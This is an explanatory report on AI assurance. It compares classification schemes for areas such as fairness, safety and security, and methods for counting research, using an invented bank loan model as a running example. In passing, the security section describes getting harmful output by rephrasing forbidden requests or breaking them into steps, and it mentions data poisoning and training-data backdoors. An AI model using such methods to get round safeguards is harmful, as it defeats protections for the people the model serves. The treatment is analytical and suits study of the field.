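# The areas of AI assurance and how much research each receives

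## What is AI assurance, and what can it be divided by?

AI assurance is the process of producing and communicating evidence that an AI system meets stated requirements. Organisations such as banks, hospitals and government departments need this evidence to decide whether to rely on a system, and so do regulators and the people the system affects. The word "assurance" came from accountancy and later spread to cyber security and quality management, according to *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The term covers very different kinds of research. Some researchers try to prove that a program can never break a given rule, while others compare how a system treats men and women. Measuring how much research each kind receives requires first deciding how to divide the field.

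The example throughout is a bank that uses a model to score loan applications. The model uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate the probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay). The bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 8%. The bank and its figures are invented.

### Verification, validation and testing

Verification checks whether the system meets its specification. Suppose the bank's specification contains two rules: the model must not take the applicant's sex as an input, and a higher income, with everything else equal, must never raise the estimated risk. An engineer can check the first rule by reading the list of inputs. To check the second, she can test thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in income. If the model is simple enough, she can instead use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the rule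 holds for every possible applicant.

Validation checks that the system does what its users need. The bank needs accurate estimates of default risk, so about 5% of the borrowers to whom the model assigns a 5% risk should default. If the developers trained the model on loans from years of low interest rates, and rates have since doubled, 9% of those borrowers may default instead. The model would then not meet the bank's needs, even though it passes every verification check.

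Formal definitions do not always separate verification and validation so clearly. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021), which reviews research back to 1985, defines verification as evaluating whether the products of a development phase satisfy the conditions set at its start. It defines validation as evaluating the system, during or at the end of development, against "specified requirements". Under that wording, validation is also a check against a document, so it would not catch a bank's failure to write down its 5% rule. The survey also gives an older pair of definitions, which the US Department of Defense wrote for simulations in 1995 and which are closer to the everyday distinction. In these, verification compares the implementation with the developer's description, and validation measures how accurate a representation the model is.

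In software engineering, testing covers every activity, from reading the code to running it, that people use to find defects and determine whether a product meets its requirements and is fit for its purpose. Batarseh and colleagues therefore treat it as including both verification and validation. Tests only sample a system's behaviour, so ten thousand pairs of loan applications without a violation of the income rule do not rule out a violation in the next pair. Where a failure could kill people, engineers also want to understand how the design works internally, which is hard with a model whose behaviour is learned from training data.

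### Four meanings of "assurance"

Assurance also involves communicating the results of these checks, which may satisfy the bank's engineers but which a regulator or customer has not seen. DSIT divides assurance into measuring how a system functions, evaluating the results against benchmarks in standards or guidelines, and communicating the findings. The aim is "justified trust", meaning trust based on reliable evidence. Without that evidence, a bank can trust a bad model, or a good model can go unused because people outside the team have no grounds to trust it.

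Other authors extend the term in several directions. Batarseh and colleagues define AI assurance broadly, as a process that runs through all stages of engineering and ensures that a system's outcomes are valid, verified, data-driven, trustworthy, explainable to a layman, ethical in their context, unbiased and fair. *Enabling Artificial Intelligence Adoption through Assurance* (Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh, 2021) similarly covers data quality, performance, statistical errors, trustworthiness and security. Both definitions include nearly any careful work on the loan model, from cleaning the repayment records to explaining refusals. This breadth is useful for surveying a field, but the verb "ensuring" in the first definition makes success a requirement. An audit that found the loan model unfair would not strictly count as assurance, even though the bank pays auditors to find such problems.

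The UK government treats AI assurance as something that organisations can buy. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, published earlier by the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), already aimed to grow an assurance industry. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledges that developers and deployers can assure their own systems, but emphasises outside firms, which can verify independently and have skills that a client may lack. DSIT counted over 524 companies in the UK market, worth about £1.01 billion in gross value added (a measure of economic output) in 2024. It estimated that this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption are reduced. Specialist third-party firms were a relatively small part of the market.

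When assurance is sold as a service, someone has to check the quality of those who sell it. The department found shortages of skills and poor access to information among assurers, and it considered three models of quality control, one of which is professional certification or registration, according to the accountants' institute in ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*. GOV.UK now labels the roadmap as published under the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, but work on it has continued. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* reports that in June 2026 the government launched a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for IT, and chaired by the technologist Emma McGuigan. The consortium's first-year tasks are to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills, and a map of the information that assurers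 need from their clients. The trade association techUK, which leads the consortium's industry group, expects any later certification scheme to start with AI auditing, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. The roadmap also introduced a fund for new assurance methods, which is worth £11 million according to OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026).

Commercial schemes are appearing at the same time. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three that the British Standards Institution launched in October. One, which would suit the loan model, is for AI products that the law does not require to undergo outside assessment. Assessors examine how well a firm identifies and controls a particular product's risks, and a firm that passes receives a certificate and a technical report.

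In machine-learning safety, "assurance" has a much narrower meaning. In 2018, Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind proposed dividing safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop at the leading machine-learning conference ICLR, adopted the scheme. Its description describes specification as defining the system's purpose, robustness as designing the system to withstand perturbations, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling the system's activity before and during operation. For the bank, assurance means watching whether default rates drift away from the estimates and being able to switch the model off. The workshop puts privacy and interpretability under assurance, verification under robustness, and fairness under specification. A fairness audit of the loan model is therefore a central case of assurance for Batarseh and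 colleagues, but it falls under specification in the workshop's scheme.

Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, defines an assurance as any property or behaviour of an artificially intelligent agent that raises or lowers a user's trust. In his running example, an unmanned ground vehicle tries to escape a pursuer on a road network. The vehicle reports its probability of success, and its operator relies on it more or less depending on that figure. In the bank, an assurance could be a warning on the loan officer's screen that the model has seen few similar applicants, or a list of reasons for a refusal. Israelsen cites credit agencies' loan algorithms as a case where governments had begun to regulate interpretability.

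Under Israelsen's definition, a green tick beside each score would be an assurance because it would raise the loan officer's trust, even if nobody had ever checked the model. Israelsen wants trust to be appropriate, but he makes that a goal for designers and leaves it out of the definition. DSIT's definition would exclude an unsupported tick because assurance, for DSIT, exists to prevent unjustified trust.

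### The assurance case

An assurance case is a document that explains why the evidence about a system supports a conclusion. Engineers call it a safety case when its main conclusion is that the system is acceptably safe in a given context. Aviation, rail and nuclear power have long relied on safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies of how people build them, mostly for AI. The common structure has three elements. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts. The argument is the rule that connects the two and gives the reason the facts support the claim.

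A small case for the loan model could run as follows.

- Claim: among applicants who would repay, the model approves women and men at rates that differ by no more than three percentage points.
- Evidence: the model rescored 20,000 past loans whose outcomes the bank knows, and approved 91% of the women who had repaid and 92% of the men.
- Argument: past borrowers are a fair stand-in for future applicants, so the one-point gap among them indicates the gap to expect.

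Even if the evidence is accurate, the case may fail because the argument is weak. The bank only knows whether the people it lent to repaid. If its loan officers used to turn away creditworthy women, those women are missing from the 20,000 records, and a model that repeats the officers' habit would look fair on this test. Writing out the argument exposes this problem, which a table of test results would not show. The bank could repair the argument by lending small sums to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and recording whether they repay.

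Lee and colleagues give several reasons why this method, which was developed for machines with precise specifications, works less well for AI. Developers discover what a large model can do after they have trained it, so they cannot list all its hazards in advance. There may be no correct answer to test against, so assessors instead show that a system is no worse than what it replaces, which often nobody ever certified (the bank's human loan officers, for example). Suppliers also change models without notice. A conventional scoring model stays as it was when it was approved, but if the bank uses a language model hosted by another company to read bank statements, last month's evidence may describe a system that no longer exists. Some researchers respond with "dynamic" cases, in which each claim depends on a live measurement, so the bank's claim would lapse on the day the gap passed three points.

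An assurance case does not have to be about safety. Lee and colleagues cite work that puts ethical principles such as fairness and transparency at the top of the case, as the example above does.

### Five ways to divide the work

Researchers studying the loan model might obtain a year of decisions from the system in use, compare approval rates for men and women with similar records, and report the gap. This single study could fit into at least five different categories.

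| Divide by | Typical categories | Where the loan study goes |
|---|---|---|
| Property sought | Safety, security, fairness, privacy, explainability | Fairness |
| Type of AI system | Knowledge-based systems, machine learning, computer vision | Machine learning |
| Lifecycle stage | Data gathering, development, deployment, live operation | Live operation |
| Field of application | Healthcare, defence, energy, finance | Finance |
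| Method | Impact assessment, bias audit, formal verification, performance testing | Bias audit |

All five are in use. Batarseh and colleagues sort by type of AI system. They left out the field of application because many papers did not state it or stated it inconsistently, which makes it hard to count by field. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, the government's online collection of case studies, can be searched by technique and by sector. It links each case to a regulatory principle and includes a table of which techniques suit which stage of a system's life. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* starts from a single field and deals with assurance for services such as energy, water and transport.

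The best way to divide AI assurance depends on the reader. A bank's procurement officer wants everything on finance, whatever the property being assured, while a statistician who works on fairness wants everything on fairness, whatever the sector. Totals from different classifications can't be compared directly. Ten papers on loan models might be counted as ten papers on machine learning under one classification, and as six on fairness, three on explainability and one on privacy under another. Both counts are correct, so a statement such as "fairness receives 60% of the work" has no meaning unless the classification is given.

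The categories overlap even within a single list. The stage table in DSIT's portfolio lists bias audits under development, deployment and live operation, but not under data gathering, although Batarseh and colleagues observe that bias can begin there. Some lists also mix two bases of division. The 2021 survey puts explainable AI, a property that researchers seek, in the same column as deep learning and computer vision, which are kinds of system. A paper that explains why a deep neural network refused a loan could go under explainable AI or deep learning, so the count for each depends on which one the reviewers choose.

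### The main areas

Researchers usually use the "areas" of assurance to mean the properties. Official lists and academic surveys name these properties differently, but the following include most of them.

| Area | Plain definition | What it means for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The system does not cause unacceptable harm | It does not push people into debts that they cannot pay |
| Security | The system withstands people who attack it | An outsider cannot alter the repayment records or steal the model |
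| Robustness | The system keeps working when inputs or conditions change | Estimates stay sound after a rise in interest rates |
| Fairness | The system does not treat people or groups unjustifiably worse than others | Women and men with equal prospects of repaying have equal chances |
| Privacy | The system does not expose or misuse personal information | Nobody can recover an applicant's finances by querying the model |
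| Explainability | People can find out why the system gave an output | A refused applicant learns that her debts decided the matter |
| Accountability | Identifiable people answer for the system | A named manager can review a refusal and reverse it |

The areas of AI assurance overlap. Robustness becomes partly a security problem when someone changes a model's inputs on purpose. For example, a loan applicant who discovers that splitting one debt into three lowers her estimated risk has found a weakness in the model's adversarial robustness, its resistance to inputs designed to make it fail. Explainable AI (XAI) and interpretability are also closely related. XAI consists of methods that show why a model gave an output. Interpretability, in its current sense, is the study of a model's internal workings, and a researcher may pursue it without trying to explain a decision to the person it affects.

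The UK fairness principle that DSIT cites covers legal rights, discrimination and unfair market outcomes, but DSIT notes that most bias audits measure only technical or statistical notions of fairness. These statistical notions can also conflict. If one group of loan applicants defaults more often than another, a bank generally has to choose between approving both groups at the same rate and approving the same share of those who would repay in each group, unless it accepts a less accurate model.

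"Safety" causes the most confusion, because it names both one area and a whole field. In the broad sense, AI safety is work on preventing any harm from AI. ICLR's workshop uses this sense when it lists fairness among safety problems. In the narrow sense, it is work on highly capable systems, covering misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend), misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The loan study is safety research in the broad sense but has almost no connection to the narrow one. It also belongs to AI ethics, the study of harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for.

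"Trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" are umbrella terms for all of these. Each refers to a list of desirable properties that varies by author. Tennison (2026), who chairs a panel that advises the UK's Government Digital Service, acknowledges in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* that "responsible", "ethical" and "trustworthy" AI are all hard to define. For the public sector, she includes effectiveness, equity, security, resilience, environmental sustainability, democratic legitimacy and value for money. If a council used the loan model to run a hardship fund, for example, the system could be fair, secure and explainable but still be poor value for money if it cost more than the clerks it replaced.

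## Which areas do the main classifications name, and do they agree?

The main classifications agree on several core areas, including privacy, fairness, safety and security, but they group them differently. The same word can also cover different work in two lists. Some of these differences come from the classifications' purposes. An agency that advises companies needs a list of things to check, while reviewers who sort hundreds of papers need a few categories that they can tell apart.

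### Five lists

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) are the work of an expert group, which published a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments on it. Under the guidelines, a trustworthy system is lawful, ethical and robust, and it meets seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
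- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The group later turned these requirements into a checklist with which developers and deployers can assess their own systems.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. It lists seven areas: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines them. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others, because a system that gives wrong answers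 is undesirable however secure and private it is.

This list may change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and the agency is preparing a revised version. The current text describes fairness partly as a concern for equity, so the revision could change that definition.

Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed papers from 2020 and 2021 to find out what researchers mean by "responsible AI". They sorted papers into five categories: trustworthy, ethical, explainable, privacy-preserving and secure AI.

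The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is an annual survey of the whole field of AI by Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute. Its chapter on responsible AI, which also counts papers, groups 14 "dimensions" into three layers.

| Layer | What it covers | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What AI systems should achieve | Validity and reliability; privacy; data stewardship; fairness and bias; transparency and auditability; explainability; autonomy and human agency; environmental sustainability; factuality and truthfulness |
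| 2 | How people manage risks technically and operationally | Security; safety; robustness |
| 3 | Who is responsible, who oversees the system, and how people obtain redress | Accountability and liability; human oversight and contestability |

The last list comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote under a mandate from the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. It deals only with general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as language models that can perform many kinds of task. It divides their risks into three groups:

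- Malicious use covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions cover unreliable behaviour and loss of control.
- Systemic risks cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

### Which areas recur

In the table below, "named" means the area appears in one of the scheme's headings. "Under" means the authors treat it as part of another heading, and a dash means it has no stated place in the list. The last column counts the schemes that name the area.

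| Area | European Commission | NIST | Göllner and colleagues | Stanford HAI | Bengio and colleagues | Named in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Named | Named | Named | Named | — | 4 |
| Safety | Named | Named | Under security | Named | Subject of the whole report | 3 |
| Fairness | Named | Named | Under ethics | Named | — | 3 |
| Accountability | Named | Named | Under ethics | Named | — | 3 |
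| Transparency | Named | Named | Under explainability | Named | — | 3 |
| Explainability | Under transparency | Named | Named | Named | — | 3 |
| Security of the system | Under robustness and safety | Named | Named | Named | — | 3 |
| Reliability | Under robustness and safety | Named | Under security | Named | Named | 3 |
| Human agency and oversight | Named | Under safety | Under ethics | Named | Named | 3 |
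| Robustness | Named | Under validity and reliability | Under security | Named | — | 2 |
| Environmental impact | Named | Under safety | Under ethics | Named | — | 2 |
| Data governance | Named | Under accountability and transparency | — | Named | — | 2 |
| Factuality | Under robustness and safety | Under validity and reliability | — | Named | Under reliability | 1 |
| Malicious use | — | Under security and resilience | — | Under security | Named | 1 |
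| Loss of control | — | — | — | — | Named | 1 |
| Labour market effects | — | — | — | — | Named | 1 |
| Trustworthiness | Title of the whole list | Title of the whole list | Named | — | — | 1 |

Privacy is a named area in four of the five schemes, more than any other area. Every scheme covers safety, reliability and human agency somewhere, though not always as named areas.

The three lists agree partly because Stanford HAI draws on the other two, so they are not independent judgements about what matters. Stanford HAI gives reference documents for each of its 14 dimensions, citing the European guidelines for 13 and the NIST framework for 10. The dimensions added in its latest edition include human agency, environmental sustainability and human oversight, all of which have counterparts in the European list of 2019. Only factuality, which covers fabricated statements by language models, has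 no European reference. The European Commission's guidelines already required accuracy, but only as one item under robustness and safety.

Two lists can also use the same heading for different things. The European requirement on "privacy and data governance" includes the quality and integrity of data, so errors in a bank's repayment records count as a failure even if no personal information leaks. Stanford HAI puts such errors under data stewardship and leaks under privacy.

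The classifications differ more on transparency. Göllner and colleagues found that papers often used it as a synonym for explainability, so they merged the two. NIST separates transparency, explainability and interpretability. Transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the decision means to the user. Suppose the bank's model refuses a loan. A log showing that it estimated the risk at 11% would provide transparency, an account of how the model combined income and debts would provide explainability, and telling the applicant that her debts are too high for her income would provide interpretability. Researchers now use "interpretability" to mean the study of a model's internals, which is closer to what NIST calls explainability, so a paper on "interpretability" may belong under that heading.

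### Properties and risks

Four of the lists consist mostly of properties that a system should have, while Bengio and colleagues list things that can go wrong. The two kinds of list are hard to convert into each other, because a system can have every property and harm can still occur. A criminal might use a language model to write messages that trick pensioners into sending money. The model may be accurate, resist intruders and protect personal data, and it does exactly what its user asked. The fraud is a clear case of malicious use, but it has no obvious place among the European requirements, except perhaps under societal well-being.

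Systemic risks are even harder to express as properties, because they result from the use of AI across a whole society. Bengio and colleagues report early signs that demand for junior workers has declined in some exposed occupations, such as writing. No test of a single writing tool would reveal this. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

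Conversely, some properties match no particular risk. A model that nobody can explain may do no harm by itself, but its faults are harder to find. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the poor understanding of models' inner workings as a technical obstacle in their chapter on risk management, rather than as one of their eight risks.

The difference affects how engineers use the lists. A property such as fairness supplies the main claim of an assurance case almost directly, as it did for the loan model. Engineers first have to translate a risk such as "malicious use" into a claim, for example that the model refuses 99% of requests for help with fraud. Someone has to decide which requests to include and what rate is acceptable, so two teams starting from the same risk could test different things.

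The scope of a risk list can also change between editions. The first *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The 2026 edition leaves out all four and focuses on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues chose this focus partly to complement other assessments, including that of a United Nations scientific panel, so the omission is not evidence that they consider bias unimportant or solved. The change brings the report closer to the narrow sense of AI safety, although the 2026 edition also covers the labour market, which that sense would not usually include.

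Stanford HAI's layers combine the two approaches. Layer 1 consists of desired properties, layer 2 of controls on risk, and layer 3 of arrangements among people. Each layer needs different evidence. For example, testers can measure accuracy by running the system, but to check accountability they have to find out who approves a release and who compensates people after a failure.

The border between layers 1 and 2 is less clear, because layer 1 includes reliability and layer 2 includes robustness, which is close to reliability under changing conditions. NIST puts both under the same heading.

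### "Trustworthy" as the whole list or as one item

The European Commission and NIST treat trustworthiness as the result of everything on their lists. NIST adds that it is only as strong as the weakest characteristic, so excellent security cannot make up for unfairness. In Göllner and colleagues' review, by contrast, "trustworthy AI" is one of five categories, alongside explainable AI and secure AI.

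This placement follows from how the reviewers built their categories. They searched four databases of peer-reviewed research and analysed 254 papers, only five of which explicitly introduced terms that define responsible AI. Those five used many terms, including fairness, soundness, dignity and solidarity. The reviewers merged terms that they judged to be synonyms or parts of a larger idea. They put fairness and accountability under ethics. They read soundness as reliability or stability and put it under security and safety, which they shortened to security. They regard trust as an outcome of a responsible system, but still kept it as a category. They also identified a sixth category, human-centred AI, and left it for a separate paper.

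The "trustworthy AI" category therefore includes surveys of trustworthy AI, frameworks for developing it, and studies of how people perceive it, such as a questionnaire measuring teachers' trust in educational software. A paper that only tests whether a loan model is fair would go under ethical AI. A reader who knows the European guidelines could see a small number beside "trustworthy AI" and conclude that researchers neglect the whole subject, when the number covers only part of it.

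Göllner and colleagues compared definitions of responsible, ethical, trustworthy and human-centred AI and found eight terms common to all four: explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, ethics, security, privacy and transparency. They merged these into ethics, security, privacy and explainability, but this grouping is open to question. Other reviewers could have kept fairness as a category and made ethics the overall heading, since accountability, privacy and safety are ethical concerns too.

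The search terms also influenced the result. The search required the word "privacy" together with a form of "ethic", "explain" or "trust", and all five categories except security correspond to those words. The categories are a reasonable way to organise the papers the search found, but they are weak evidence that research on responsible AI naturally falls into these five parts.

### Security from attack and security from misuse

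"Security" can mean protecting an AI system from people who attack it, or protecting everyone else from people who use it to do harm. NIST's examples of common security concerns are of the first kind, such as adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause mistakes), data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and the theft of models or data. NIST covers misuse under the related idea of resilience, which includes both abuse of a model and unexpected events. Stanford HAI's definition of security covers both kinds, describing a secure system as safe from "cyber threats and misuse".

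The cyberattacks in the *International AI Safety Report* are attacks that people carry out with the help of AI. The report cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. This skill is a concern even if the agent itself is secure, because criminals could use it against a hospital's computers.

Some research covers both attacks on AI systems and misuse of them. Users can sometimes get harmful output from a language model by rephrasing a forbidden request or breaking it into small steps. This is an attack because it defeats the model's defences, and its purpose is usually misuse. Researchers who study the problem might publish under security, safety or adversarial robustness. Theft of the bank's loan model, however, is purely an attack, and fraud with an openly available language model is purely misuse. A figure for "AI security research" is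 hard to interpret unless the authors state which of these they included.

### Dividing by lifecycle stage

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) groups assurance methods by the stage of development at which engineers use them. None of its headings names a value, so it avoids most of these disputes.

1. Data management: engineers collect, label and prepare the data, and set some aside for testing.
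2. Model learning: they choose a type of model and train it.
3. Model verification: they check, by tests or mathematical proof, that the trained model meets its requirements on inputs it has not seen.
4. Model deployment: they integrate the model into a larger system, monitor it and update it.

The stages form a spiral, in which engineers return to training or collect more data if a model fails verification. Ashmore and colleagues also note that machine learning uses "validation" in a special sense, for developers' repeated checks on a model during training. A paper may therefore report "validation" even though nobody examined users' needs.

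For each stage they set out what assurance requires of its products. A data set should have four qualities, which they illustrate mostly with image recognition:

- Relevant: a data set with only German road signs would not be relevant to a car that will drive in Britain.
- Complete: the data should cover the range of situations the system may meet. Ashmore and colleagues include failures elsewhere in the system, such as a cracked camera lens, and deliberate attacks.
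- Balanced: if nearly all the data describe people between 20 and 40, a model for all ages may work badly for the rest.
- Accurate: labels and measurements should be right, although some cases are ambiguous, such as whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a cyclist.

Values such as security also appear within these headings. A hidden "backdoor", which an attacker plants in the data to control the model's behaviour on certain inputs, is a security problem, but Ashmore and colleagues discuss it under relevance. They discuss adversarial inputs mainly under completeness, and unwanted bias mainly under relevance. A reader looking for all the work on security would have to search every stage. The division also starts from the value of safety, because Ashmore and colleagues limit "assurance" to evidence that supports arguments about safety.

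Classifying methods by engineering stage shows where they are missing. At the data stage, the paper reports relatively few methods for preprocessing and few for making data accurate. It suggests that researchers neglect accuracy because so many reuse the same public data sets, such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. A classification by property would hide this gap, because poor data can harm safety, fairness and reliability at once.

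### One study in every scheme

A hypothetical study illustrates how much the choice of scheme matters. A company protects its language model with a toxicity filter that scores each message for abusiveness and blocks any above a threshold. Researchers collect 1,000 harmless messages in African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar that many Black Americans speak, and 1,000 in standard American English. The filter blocks 180 of the messages in African American English and 60 of the others, so it is three times as likely to block a harmless message written in the dialect.

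Under the European Commission's guidelines, this is mainly a failure of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, which requires developers to avoid unfair bias. It also concerns technical robustness and safety, which includes accuracy. If people whose messages are blocked cannot appeal, the company also has an accountability problem, because accountability includes accessible redress.

The study also fits Stanford HAI's fairness and bias dimension, in layer 1. The definition covers systematic disadvantage across groups and takes account of cultural context, and its example is a bank that compares error rates between groups. But the filter is a safety control, so a reviewer could instead put the study in layer 2, under safety.

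Göllner and colleagues put each paper into a single category by its main content. They treat fairness as part of ethics, so the study would count as ethical AI, and their totals would not show that it was about fairness. If most of the paper had been about a method for showing which words triggered the filter, it would count as explainable AI. The study could also be missing from the review, because the search only returned papers that mentioned privacy.

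The study fits two categories in NIST's framework. It belongs under "valid and reliable" because the rates of 18% and 6% are false positive rates, which NIST treats as a measure of accuracy, and NIST suggests reporting accuracy separately for different segments of the data. The gap between the two rates is also a harmful bias, which comes under "fair".

NIST divides bias into three types, and the study could involve any of them. The bias is statistical if the training data contained few messages in the dialect, human-cognitive if the people who labelled the data misread the dialect as aggressive, and systemic if the company's procedures never involve anyone who speaks it. All three can occur without any prejudice. A company using the framework to check its filter benefits from seeing the problem under both headings, but a reviewer using it to count papers has to choose one heading or count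 the study twice.

The study has no clear place in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because this edition excludes bias. It would have belonged under bias in the 2025 edition. The nearest risk in the 2026 edition is unreliability, under malfunctions, since the filter makes mistakes at its own task. The report's examples of unreliability are fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice, which are errors in what a model produces. The study might also be useful in the chapter on safeguards, as evidence that a filter has drawbacks for harmless users.

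In the scheme of Ashmore and colleagues, the study belongs to model verification, because the researchers tested a finished filter on new inputs. The scheme was designed for safety-critical systems, so it applies to a toxicity filter only by extension. If the researchers then looked for the cause, their work would move to data management, and its place there would depend on what they found. Labels from people who misread the dialect would make the data inaccurate, while a shortage of messages in the dialect would make them unbalanced. If most of the training messages in the dialect were abusive, the data would be incomplete, because the filter could learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse. An engineer could use these distinctions to decide whether to relabel the existing messages or collect new ones. They would not help a civil rights lawyer find research on discrimination, because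 she would have no reason to search under "model verification".

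## How can the amount of research in an area be counted?

Counting the research in an area takes five steps: choosing a corpus, defining the areas, assigning each paper to an area, checking a sample of the assignments, and reporting a number or a share. The third step requires thousands of decisions about where studies like the one on the toxicity filter belong. Researchers choose differently at every step, and their totals for "AI safety" range from about 2,000 papers to about 45,000.

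### Choosing the corpus

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, studied whether research on AI safety deals with harm to Black people. They collected every main-track paper from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences (four on machine learning, three on language processing, and three on ethics and society). After they removed 54 papers with no usable abstract, 69,290 remained. They excluded workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, so their figures leave out safety studies that companies publish only on their own websites.

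Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They used 12 conferences over the same years, but included workshop papers and demonstrations that appear in the proceedings, for a total of 102,329 papers. They left out preprints partly because many authors post a paper online while a conference is still reviewing it, so it would be counted twice.

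The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project, has a much larger corpus. Its Merged Academic Corpus covers over 280 million articles from five sources, according to ETO's *Documentation*. Software removes duplicates by comparing titles, abstracts, references and identifiers. But about half the articles have no abstract, many Chinese journals are missing, and the latest years are incomplete because the sources take time to add new work. A fall in the last year of a chart may therefore only reflect this delay.

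The choice of corpus matters most for areas whose researchers publish in a few places. The three ethics conferences published only 2.5% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's corpus, but 139 of the 254 that focus on race. A count that used only the machine-learning and language conferences would have missed more than half of the papers on race.

### Four ways to assign papers

**Keyword search** takes the least work. Roytburg and Miller wrote lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then tested them on 225 papers whose subject they already knew. The lists found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. The safety list also wrongly flagged 41% of the papers that weren't about safety, and the ethics list wrongly flagged 56% of those that weren't about ethics.

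Many of these errors arise because a word has several meanings. The safety list includes the bare words "testing" and "validation", which occur in every kind of machine-learning paper. "Alignment" can mean giving an AI system the right goals or lining up two medical images. *Summary of The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that about 14% of AI papers contain at least one of 13 trustworthy-AI keywords. "Reliability" and "robustness" were the most frequent, possibly because researchers are expected to measure them in any system.

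The size of the error also varies by field. Roytburg and Miller used a language model to remove irrelevant papers from the keyword results, which reduced the total from 11,831 to 6,442. The model removed only 11 of 613 papers from ICLR, but 4,018 of 6,174 from the main archive of language-processing research.

**Citation clusters** are groups of papers that software forms mainly from the citations between them. A cluster can include relevant papers that don't use the expected words. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (methods by which a system learns its goals from people). They began with 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They narrowed these to 13 by reading titles, then read sample papers from each and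 dropped any cluster in which under 40% seemed relevant. The remaining eight contained 15,197 papers.

Counting whole clusters includes some irrelevant papers and misses relevant ones in other clusters. Toner and Acharya estimated that between 56% and 96% of the papers in each chosen cluster were relevant, which implies a total of about 12,400 relevant papers. The five clusters they dropped at the last step contained perhaps 500 more. Clusters also change as new papers cite old ones. CSET updated its map before the study came out, so the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form.

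CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* found that papers on explainability, security and privacy were concentrated in fairly few clusters, while papers that mentioned safety, reliability or robustness were spread across many. Counting clusters would therefore tend to miss more of the work on robustness than of the work on privacy.

In **hand coding**, people read the papers, or at least the abstracts, and label them. Readers can tell one sense of "alignment" from another, but they are slow. At one minute per abstract, Silva and Oduro's corpus would take one person about 29 working weeks. Readers also disagree. ETO's staff labelled 2,806 articles as relevant or not to AI safety, and when other researchers independently labelled 256 of them, the labels matched for 75% of those. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports similar figures for a seemingly simpler task. Five coders read 911 abstracts from many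 disciplines, and agreed on 79% when deciding whether an abstract mentioned a research method and on 75% when deciding whether the method was AI.

**Language models** can apply written definitions to every abstract in a large corpus, but the count depends on the model. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), a survey of language technology for Africa, gave the same 36,494 papers to two models. One selected 1,630 papers and the other 2,281. After people checked the selections, the total was 1,902, so the first model's count was 14% too low and the second's was 20% too high.

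The count also depends on how researchers tell the model to handle doubtful cases. The classifier in *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) favoured precision, the share of selected papers that belong, and missed an estimated 1,700 biology papers among the 15,651 it rejected. The classifier in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate text-generating systems, favoured recall, the share of relevant papers that are found. Almost all its errors were papers it should have left out. Both choices are reasonable, since a missed paper does little harm to a comparison between biological fields but cannot be recovered later in a survey that aims to be complete.

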